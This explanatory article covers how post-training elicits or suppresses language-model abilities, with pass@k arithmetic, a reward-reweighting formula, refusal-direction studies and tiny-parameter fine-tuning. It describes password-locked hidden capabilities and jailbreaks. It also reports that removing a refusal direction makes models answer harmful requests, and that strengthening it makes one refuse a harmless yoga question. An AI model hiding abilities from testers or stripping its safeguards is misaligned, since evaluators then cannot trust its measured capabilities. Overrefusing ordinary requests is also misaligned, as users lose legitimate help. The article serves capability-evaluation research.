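# How training brings out or suppresses a model's abilities, and what tests of fine-tuned models can show

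## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it does not show?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Whether a model "can" do something therefore depends on how often it succeeds, with which prompts, and over how many attempts.

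Developers train models in stages, and the later stages can greatly raise or lower their success rates. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not show it under the test's conditions. The difference matters most in tests for dangerous skills, where wrongly concluding that a model lacks a skill could lead a developer to release it without the safeguards it needs.

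### From base model to released model

The first stage of training is pretraining. An optimisation procedure runs the network over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it predicts each next token slightly better. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, but all it does is continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

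All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other, commonly through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, an automatic check marks each attempt (for example, by testing whether code passes its tests), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Refusal training uses the same techniques to make the model decline harmful requests. The released model is the final version, which users and most outside testers can access.

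The Allen Institute for AI has published all of these stages for its Olmo 3 models, including the data and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the larger base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine days, including several runs of the same stage with different settings. The two phases are not cleanly separated, because base training includes a late stage of 100 billion tokens, called "midtraining", that deliberately adds instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. If post-training then brings out an ability surprisingly easily, this material may be part of the reason.

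The uneven division of effort between pretraining and post-training fits an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. As Laubrock (2026) summarises it in *Represented but misread*, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. One supporting finding is that a few well-chosen examples, or a suitable prompt, can get a base model to behave much like a fully post-trained one. Training time alone proves little, though, because nine days on a thousand GPUs is ample time for a model to learn something new.

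Refusal training makes a model's abilities harder to test, because testers can't tell from a refusal what the model would have written otherwise. Developers get around this with a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without refusing and that they normally do not release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such versions as lacking safeguards and other harmlessness training. The company tested several of them during development, along with versions that had the safety training and the final candidate for release. Unlike a base model, a helpful-only model has gone through the post-training that makes it follow instructions. Comparing it with the released model therefore shows roughly what the safety training changed, while comparing the base model with the released model mixes the effects of all the post-training stages.

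### Architecture and weights

An ability that a model already had before post-training was present in its pretrained weights. People sometimes say such an ability was "already in the architecture", which is wrong if taken literally. The architecture is the design of the network: how many layers it has, how they connect, and what calculation each performs. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, used in those calculations. Before pretraining the weights are random, and a network with random weights writes gibberish however good its design.

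An early experiment with code shows how much a model's abilities depend on its weights. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT models on a further 100 billion tokens of Python code and called the result Codex. They tested both on 164 hand-written programming problems, with one attempt per problem. A GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none of them, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. Scale did not make up for the missing training either. A Codex model with 85 million weights did about as well as GPT-Neo, another developer's general model, which had 2.7 billion weights but only a small share of code in its training data.

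The architecture fixes how many numbers the network can store and how much calculation goes into each token, and training cannot change either limit. These limits restrict what a model with that architecture could learn, but they are of very little help in working out what a given set of weights has learned.

### Exhibiting and possessing

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional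 translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because success would then show only that the model can look words up. If a suitable prompt exists but the developer or auditor does not know it, the capability is *hidden* from them.

Greenblatt and colleagues offer this as an informal account, and the word "reasonable" is somewhat vague. Five worked examples in a prompt, for instance, might only make clear what the tester wants, or they might teach the model the method. Still, the account explains why it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. One good prompt is enough to prove the ability is there, but even after a thousand prompts fail, someone may find one that works. The same goes for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Because people keep finding new ones, Greenblatt and colleagues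 treat the results of current techniques as a lower bound on what someone could get the model to do.

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, even at maximum reasoning effort, because a better prompt or better tools might raise the score. In its August 2026 update on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort is a sensible choice, but the result is an upper bound only in the sense that users on lower settings will probably see less.

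"Elicitation" here includes training, as long as the training brings out something the model already had. Some definitions are narrower. The one by Greenblatt and colleagues covers only what a person with ordinary access could exploit through prompts, and they acknowledge that it leaves out abilities that someone with the weights could bring out by easy fine-tuning. Similarly, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. That seems too strict for some cases. If a model never solves a type of problem but usually does after training on ten examples, those examples can hardly have contained the whole skill.

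Researchers can also look for an ability in the network's internal states, without finding a prompt that makes the model show it. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether those states contain a particular piece of information. Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. When the task was to judge whether a statement was true, including statements containing "not", the probes were right almost every time in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training fixed this. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, the probes again did well, but the models' answers were poor and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers worse on average.

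So a network can hold information that its answers do not reflect. This is not enough for an ability in Greenblatt's sense, which also requires a prompt that makes the model use the information. Classifiers that only count words and short phrases also separated the human texts from the AI texts, so information that separates the texts can be present without any knowledge of who wrote them.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

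Since a model's answers vary, one attempt per problem is a poor measure of a rare ability. The usual remedy is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The obvious way to measure it, drawing k answers per problem and looking for a success, gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

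pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every group contains a success and the value is 1.

Suppose a model answers a problem 10 times and gets it right twice. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong ones. The estimated chance of getting at least one right answer in five attempts is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Averaged over many repetitions, this formula gives the correct value. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

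Whether a test reveals an ability can depend on how many attempts the model gets. For three of their problems, Chen and colleagues report that a single answer from the largest Codex model is correct with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A tester who tries the third problem once will almost certainly record a failure. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Over the whole test, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100.

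However, a high pass@k can overstate a model's ability. A correct answer among k candidates is useful only if it can be identified, which is easy for code with tests and hard for an essay or a laboratory plan. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were used to select from 100 answers, and 44.5% when the answer the model rated most probable was selected instead. Lucky guesses also raise the score. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 20 random guesses will almost always include the right one. The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so a comparison at one fixed temperature can put a model at a disadvantage.

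### Accessible support

Counting everything a model could produce with enough attempts as an ability would give almost every language model every ability that can be shown in text. The last step of a language model is a function called softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite string of tokens too, unless the sampling rules exclude it. In mathematical terms, these strings are all in the model's support, which is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. They include a correct proof of any provable theorem. By the same standard, a program that picks tokens at random would also have every ability, even though with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 100-token piece of code is about one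 in 10⁴⁷⁰.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, replace this with *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and further optimisation. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and capability creation if it changes the set so that the model can produce behaviours it could not produce before. They argue that the name of the training method does not determine which of the two has happened. SFT can teach a model something new if the example answers come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only make an existing success more frequent (the next section gives the formula).

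Li and Liu picture a base model's behaviours as a landscape. Some lie in *basins*, where ordinary sampling finds them regularly, and some in *tails*, where they turn up only over many attempts. The Codex problems with success rates of 0.9 and 0.005 would be examples of a basin and a tail. Others sit behind *barriers*, because success takes a chain of unlikely steps. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in 10²⁰, which is too rare to find by repeated sampling. But if a checker can confirm each step, and a search program keeps the correct ones and retries the rest, the task takes only about 200 tries at single steps. Success then comes from a change in how the system generates its attempts, and Li and Liu place such cases towards the creation end of the scale.

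They present accessible support as a diagnostic tool that has no single correct measure and is relative to the model, the sampling method, how success is judged and the budget. Others set numerical thresholds. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible if the chance of a correct answer exceeds some threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, a tiny one below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which it is reliable. Between them, the model sometimes succeeds. Training that lifts a task out of this middle band counts as elicitation, and training that lifts it out of the bottom band counts as creation.

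Whether a model counts as having an ability can depend on the thresholds a tester chooses. GPT models about the size of GPT-Neo solved close to 0% of the programming problems even with 100 attempts at each, so by that measure training on code seems to have created the ability. With 100,000 attempts, training might instead seem to have brought out an ability the models already had. Even a long run of failures doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 independent attempts with no successes, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. At that rate, someone with an automatic checker and the money for a million attempts would collect more than 300 correct answers. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it gives the number of attempts.

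Training can also suppress an ability, so that ordinary prompts and amounts of effort no longer bring out the behaviour even though what underlies it is still in the weights. Refusal training is a common example, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which harmlessness training, and "unlearning" meant to delete dangerous knowledge, often only hid the ability. A suppressed ability is easier to restore than one that has been lost. If a reworded request or a very short round of training brings it back, it was probably still in the weights. But a model that regains an ability after fine-tuning may have learned it afresh, and the final score would look the same. To remove that doubt, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities behind a password themselves, so they knew in advance that the abilities were there.

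## How does training change what a model shows?

Post-training can make a model succeed routinely where it rarely did before, or almost stop giving a common answer, just by changing the probabilities of answers it could already produce. For reinforcement learning, a short formula describes this change exactly under idealised conditions, and helps identify cases where training must have done more than change those probabilities.

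### The reweighting formula

In reinforcement learning, every answer receives a score, the reward. A model trained only to raise its average reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For one fixed prompt, the aim is then to maximise

average reward of answers from q − β × KL(q ‖ p0)

Here p0(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, and R(y) is the reward for y. The KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p0) = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p0(y)], measures how far q has moved from p0. It is zero when q and p0 are identical, and it grows when the trained model often gives answers that used to be rare. The positive number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points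 out that the objective is the same whether the reward reflects human preferences or an automatic check of correctness.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best q. The probabilities must add up to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier λ. Differentiating with respect to q(y) and setting the result to zero gives

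R(y) − β(log[q(y)/p0(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranged, this is log q(y) = log p0(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

q(y) = p0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

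Z drops out when one compares two answers, a and b:

log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p0(a)/p0(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

The log-odds of a against b after training equal the log-odds before training plus the reward for a minus the reward for b, divided by β. A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds its initial disadvantage in log-odds.

### Raising and suppressing

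Suppose a base model takes the correct approach to a problem 1% of the time. That approach earns a reward of 1, and any other approach earns 0. The odds of the correct approach start at 1 to 99. With β = 0.2, training multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148, and the probability rises to about 60%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 99%.

With β = 0.2, the best success rate is 60%, because raising it further would increase the penalty by more than the average reward. At 60%, the average reward is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18. At 100%, the average reward would be 1, but the penalty would be 0.92, which would leave 0.08.

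Small changes in β can greatly change how often the model uses the correct approach. The same reward raises its share to only 7% at β = 0.5, but to 36% at β = 0.25. The base model would have had a 63% chance of using the correct approach at least once in 100 attempts, but a tester who saw the score go from 1% to over 99% might well think that the model had learned something new.

The same arithmetic applies to suppression. Say the base model gives a certain kind of answer 60% of the time, and training assigns it a reward 1 lower than the alternative. With β = 0.1, its probability falls to about 0.007%. Someone who samples 100 answers has less than a 1% chance of seeing it, but someone who samples 10,000 has about a 50% chance.

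No finite reward can reduce a positive probability to zero. In this idealised setting, suppression is also fully reversible, because training the suppressed model with the opposite reward and the same β would restore the original 60%. In actual reinforcement learning, the model would first have to produce the suppressed answer, which happens about once in 15,000 samples, whereas supervised fine-tuning could supply examples of it. The 0.007% figure also applies to only one prompt, and training may have changed the probabilities for a reworded request much less.

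### Where the formula stops working

The formula gives the best possible q, but training may not reach it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective. These algorithms also learn from sampled answers, which matters when the base probability of success is close to zero. If that probability is one in 10²⁰, the formula still allows training to raise it to 50%, with β at about 0.02. But a billion samples would have only a one in 100 billion chance of containing a success, so training would almost certainly have no success to reward.

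Li and Liu fit SFT into the same framework by defining the reward of an answer y as β log[p_demo(y)/p0(y)], where p_demo(y) is its probability among the example answers. The formula then gives q = p_demo. This reward can describe any change in probabilities, provided p0 is never zero, so the size of the ratio is more informative than the fact that the formula fits. The ratio is modest if the base model could easily have produced the kind of answer in the examples. If a stronger model wrote them using methods the base model hardly ever uses, the ratio can be enormous, and it grows without limit as p0 approaches zero. Li and Liu treat this divergence as the boundary between elicitation and creation. The comparison has to be between kinds of answer, because any particular long text is improbable even for a model that could easily have written something equivalent.

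Tools and exploration, such as the step-by-step search described earlier, change where candidate answers come from. A model that can run code or look up documents, for example, can get information that its weights don't contain. The answers a base model gives without tools or exploration therefore don't reliably show what training can reinforce.

Li and Liu turn their picture of basins (regular behaviours), tails (rare ones) and barriers (chains of unlikely steps) into four regimes of training:

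- *Demonstration-covered elicitation:* the behaviour lies in a basin, and the training examples cover it well. Training makes it more dependable, as when a model learns to keep to a format. SFT and reinforcement learning may have similar effects here.
- *Tail reweighting:* the behaviour lies in a tail, like the correct approach with a 1% probability. Selecting and rewarding the rare successes can raise scores sharply.
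- *Barrier-crossing discovery:* the behaviour lies behind a barrier. Training has to work together with something that preserves progress along the way, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.
- *Unsupported regimes:* the base probability is zero, so there is nothing to reweight, and the model needs new information or a different learning process.

Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the unsupported category is a limiting case for text. In practice, it is hard to tell a very high barrier from missing support.

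Li and Liu also argue that comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning are often unfair. Reinforcement learning can select among the model's own successes, while SFT may have only a fixed set of human-written examples. A fairer comparison would use those successes as the SFT training data.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, made this comparison in an artificial setting where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, for example replacing "ae" with "c". They then gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter, and rewarded it only for correctly formatted answers that ended in the right letter. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded the model's limit of 256 tokens. At the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model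 solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on problems from only the three easier levels, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The model did this by combining rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. Pretraining had included no combined steps like this, but after about 12,500 rounds of reinforcement learning they outnumbered the original steps. SFT on successful attempts improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first, then levelled off. SFT trained the model to copy every step in a successful attempt, including invalid ones, whereas reinforcement learning also made steps that were common in failed attempts less likely.

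This result is hard to describe as reweighting alone, because the formula treats every prompt separately while a network uses the same weights for all of them. A shortcut that earns a reward on an easy string can therefore become available on a hard one. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. Researchers still disagree about how often reinforcement learning expands what a model can do in this way on ordinary mathematics and code.

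### A thin layer over existing computation?

The formula describes only the probabilities of answers. The same change in probabilities could come from a small change to the network or an extensive one, and a small one should be easier to undo.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a small adjustment around them, which they called a "wrapper". In one experiment, they pretrained small transformers mainly to count the letter *a* in strings, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. Models trained on such data did well only on strings with that pattern, which suggests they were still counting *a* and adding one. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the original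 skill and made the models worse at the new task. Probes could still read the number of *a*s from the models' internal states.

The team found something similar in small models that write children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, and 30 steps of retraining raised this to 56%. A comparison model whose pretraining data contained no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. The faster recovery is good evidence that the first model had kept much of the ability.

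Jain and colleagues used small models and deliberately gave some of them a shortcut that relied on the old skill. They also used low learning rates, so each training step changed the weights only slightly. With a higher learning rate, fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation. The experiments show that wrappers can form, but not how common they are in large models.

Later work on larger models supports part of this account. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The study traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the state they were in when the prompt had no hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Copying the base model's weights for such heads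 into post-trained models made little difference, so post-training apparently did not create the tendency in those heads.

Training changed when and how strongly the models used this mechanism. A final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 tests. In two models, Gupta and colleagues then swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after that stage. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. These results are for multiple-choice questions, and the same heads play only a modest part when models answer in their own words.

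The changes to the weights are more spread out than the word "wrapper" implies. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning and preference training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in the ten models they studied, but that those weights were spread over nearly all of the network's matrices. In a model with 8 billion weights, even 5% is 400 million, so removing a handful of neurons is unlikely to undo the training as neatly as it did in the letter-counting models.

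The effect of training depends on what the model learns from. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained to reason at length. For each model, they sorted the reasoning steps into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they looked for an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that would make it take such a step. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the reasoning model was used to determine when to apply each adjustment. If training had mainly taught the model when to take steps it already knew, this hybrid should perform almost as well as the reasoning model.

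With four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores on average. With four models trained by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, they closed about 11%. The clearest comparison involves two reasoning models that started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and ended up about equally good. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores were as follows:

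| Training of the reasoning model | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 82% | 96% |
| SFT on a stronger model's reasoning | 61% | 66% | 98% |

This roughly fits the reweighting account. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts mostly changed when the model used the kinds of step it already had, while imitating a stronger model seems to have added or altered steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for SFT could also mean that their method failed to find the right adjustments. The 76% may be somewhat inflated, because the hybrid used the reasoning model throughout and intervened only where the two models predicted different next tokens.

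### Refusal inside the network

Refusal is one of the most closely studied examples of suppression. At each layer, a network represents a token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. These numbers define a point in a high-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a pattern that can be stronger or weaker. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depended largely on one such direction in each of 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. When the researchers removed it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, and their other abilities hardly changed. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests as well. One model declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

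The finding fits the idea that refusal training leaves the underlying abilities in place, but a single direction does not fully explain refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently. They also found ranges of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in which every direction affects refusal.

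*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. Each kind had its own direction, yet strengthening any of them made the models refuse almost everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals, such as whether they cited safety or a lack of information. Joad and colleagues explain this by a core of internal features that the different kinds of refusal share, and more specialised features for particular subjects and styles. Arditi and colleagues were therefore right that a simple change can control refusal, but the mechanism has more parts than their title implies.

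Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are almost at right angles. The main trigger for refusal was information about harmfulness in two of four models, and about moral content more broadly in a third. The evidence for the fourth was unclear. A model's failure to refuse is therefore weak evidence that it did not recognise a request as harmful.

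*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions stored facts in almost the same places, and the direction that separates true from false statements was very similar. Refusal changed much more. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and the post-trained version refused 98%. The odds of refusal rose by a factor of about 180, not far from the 148 in the example with β = 0.2, so judging by outputs alone, the change could look like simple reweighting.

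However, the base model's refusal direction had little influence inside the post-trained version. Removing it left the post-trained version's refusal rate at 95%, while removing that version's own direction cut the rate to 1%. Post-training had made an existing behaviour far more common, partly through new internal mechanisms. So if a base model already shows a behaviour, post-training did not create it from nothing, but the released model may still produce it through a new mechanism.

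## How little training does it take to bring out an ability?

Post-training can alter hundreds of millions of weights without adding much new information to them. To find out how much information a model needs to show an ability, researchers have limited training to changes that fit in a few bytes. A few bytes can't hold a whole skill, so if such a change greatly improves a model, nearly everything the skill requires must already have been in the weights.

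### Thirteen trained numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took this approach furthest, with a method called TinyLoRA. A parameter is any number that training adjusts. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in every weight matrix of a network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes each matrix W, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters for a model with 8 billion weights.

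A variant called LoRA-XS uses structure that W already has. A standard technique from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, breaks W down into patterns ranked by strength. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest patterns and trains only an r × r matrix that remixes them. TinyLoRA replaces that small matrix with a weighted sum of random ones:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V contain the strongest patterns of W, and the matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, each of which changes many weights at once. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so training can adjust as few as one number for the whole network.

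Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba, using reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Training just 13 numbers raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training a single number added about 4 percentage points.

The update's 13 numbers, at 16 bits each, take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. The training set has 7,500 problems, so the update has less than 0.03 bits per problem and cannot store memorised answers.

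The team also trained models on harder problems and tested them on six benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K. Training 196 numbers raised the same Qwen model's average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, which was 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which raised it to 55.2%. Larger models needed smaller updates. Training 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-weight model 66% of its full gain, while training 16 gave a 3-billion-weight version only 29%.

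An update of 26 bytes can hold about as much information as a very short prompt, which could hardly teach arithmetic. But a small change can still add the one thing a model lacks, such as the habit of combining rules it already knows, which let the string-rewriting model begin to solve hard problems. If a few bytes were enough to teach a model such a habit, Li and Liu's definition would count the result as capability creation, even though the model already had nearly everything it needed. So a small update is good evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights, but the model's success rate before training shows whether it could use that knowledge. The model that received the 26-byte update clearly could, since it solved three-quarters of the GSM8K problems before training.

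### Why imitation takes more room

SFT did much worse than reinforcement learning with such small updates. It brought the same model to 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits of information, or about 3.2 if the model succeeds 76% of the time. The attempts also differ in wording, but those differences are mostly unrelated to the reward and tend to cancel out over many samples.

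In SFT, the model learns to predict every token of an example solution. If a solution has 150 tokens and the model needs an average of half a bit of information to predict each one, that comes to 75 bits, most of which may concern phrasing and layout. The training data doesn't mark which tokens matter for getting the answer right, so SFT uses its limited capacity to fit all of them.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The SFT runs trained the model on solutions it had not written, and Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might work differently.

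### Random weights, random noise and steering

Methods other than TinyLoRA also work with very few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across several model families, sizes and types of task. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

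The curve also shows that the first half of the gain took far fewer parameters than the rest. This may be because the first few parameters get the model to give the kind of answer the task calls for, while later ones correct more specific mistakes.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model instead of training it step by step. They tested the result, repeated this thousands of times, and measured how often the noise improved the model's score by at least a given margin. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, such improvements were more common in larger models. Most of the improved versions were specialized. For example, noise that helped with mathematics might hurt performance in chemistry.

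To turn this into a training method, Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 noisy versions of a model, kept the 50 that did best on some training problems, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computation. Specifying which 50 of 5,000 versions to keep takes only about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. The noise contains no information about the task, so those 50 bytes are all the information the method gets from the training problems.

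Part of the gain came from voting, however. The best single version did much worse than the group of 50, and models trained by reinforcement learning also improved when their final answer was chosen by a vote among 50 answers. On Countdown, a number puzzle, voting raised their accuracy to about 79%.

The method barely worked on networks that had not been pretrained, and it failed on a GPT-2 model of about 0.1 billion weights. Deliberate suppression probably doesn't explain the gains, because the method also worked on an Olmo 3 base model, whose training data are public.

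Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. When they pretrained the network on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, adding noise to its weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a straight line well. Without pretraining, noise had little effect on the predictions. When they pretrained the network only on lines, it already predicted them almost perfectly, so noise couldn't help. These results suggest that language models may show the effect because pretraining on varied data gives them many ways of continuing a text, and small changes to the weights can select among them.

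Reasoning can also be brought out without changing any weights. Venhoff and colleagues built hybrid models that used a reasoning model to determine when to adjust a base model's internal activity. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids adjusted this activity at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In checks on two pairs of models, the method closed about 77% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models. Random adjustments of the same size made the base model do worse than no adjustment at all. Using the learned adjustments but picking the kind of reasoning step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

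These controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the network would have worked. But the experiment provides weaker evidence than TinyLoRA about how small a change can bring out an ability, because a fully trained reasoning model still determined when to intervene.

### Format, length and leaked problems

Some of the gains from tiny updates have little to do with mathematics. A program that marks answers may reject a correct number because it is in the wrong place, and very little training can teach a model to put it in the right place. Gan and Isola checked for this on GSM8K with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model. Their voting method scored 86.7%, of which 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. A large part of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning also came from better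 formatting.

Much of the 15-point gain in the TinyLoRA results may also come from fitting the model to a particular test format. Morris and colleagues report two set-ups, which differ in their prompts, among other things. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76% on GSM8K in one and 88.2% in the other. In the second set-up, training 13 numbers raised the score by only 3.6 points, to 91.8%, though the training problems were also different.

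Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, in particular by writing longer answers. In their experiments, larger updates tended to produce both higher rewards and longer answers. A model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so a longer answer lets it do more calculation on a problem. If training makes a model use that extra calculation to work through the problem, it has brought out an ability that short answers would not have shown. This differs from correcting the format of a right answer, because a reader could already have seen that the answer was right.

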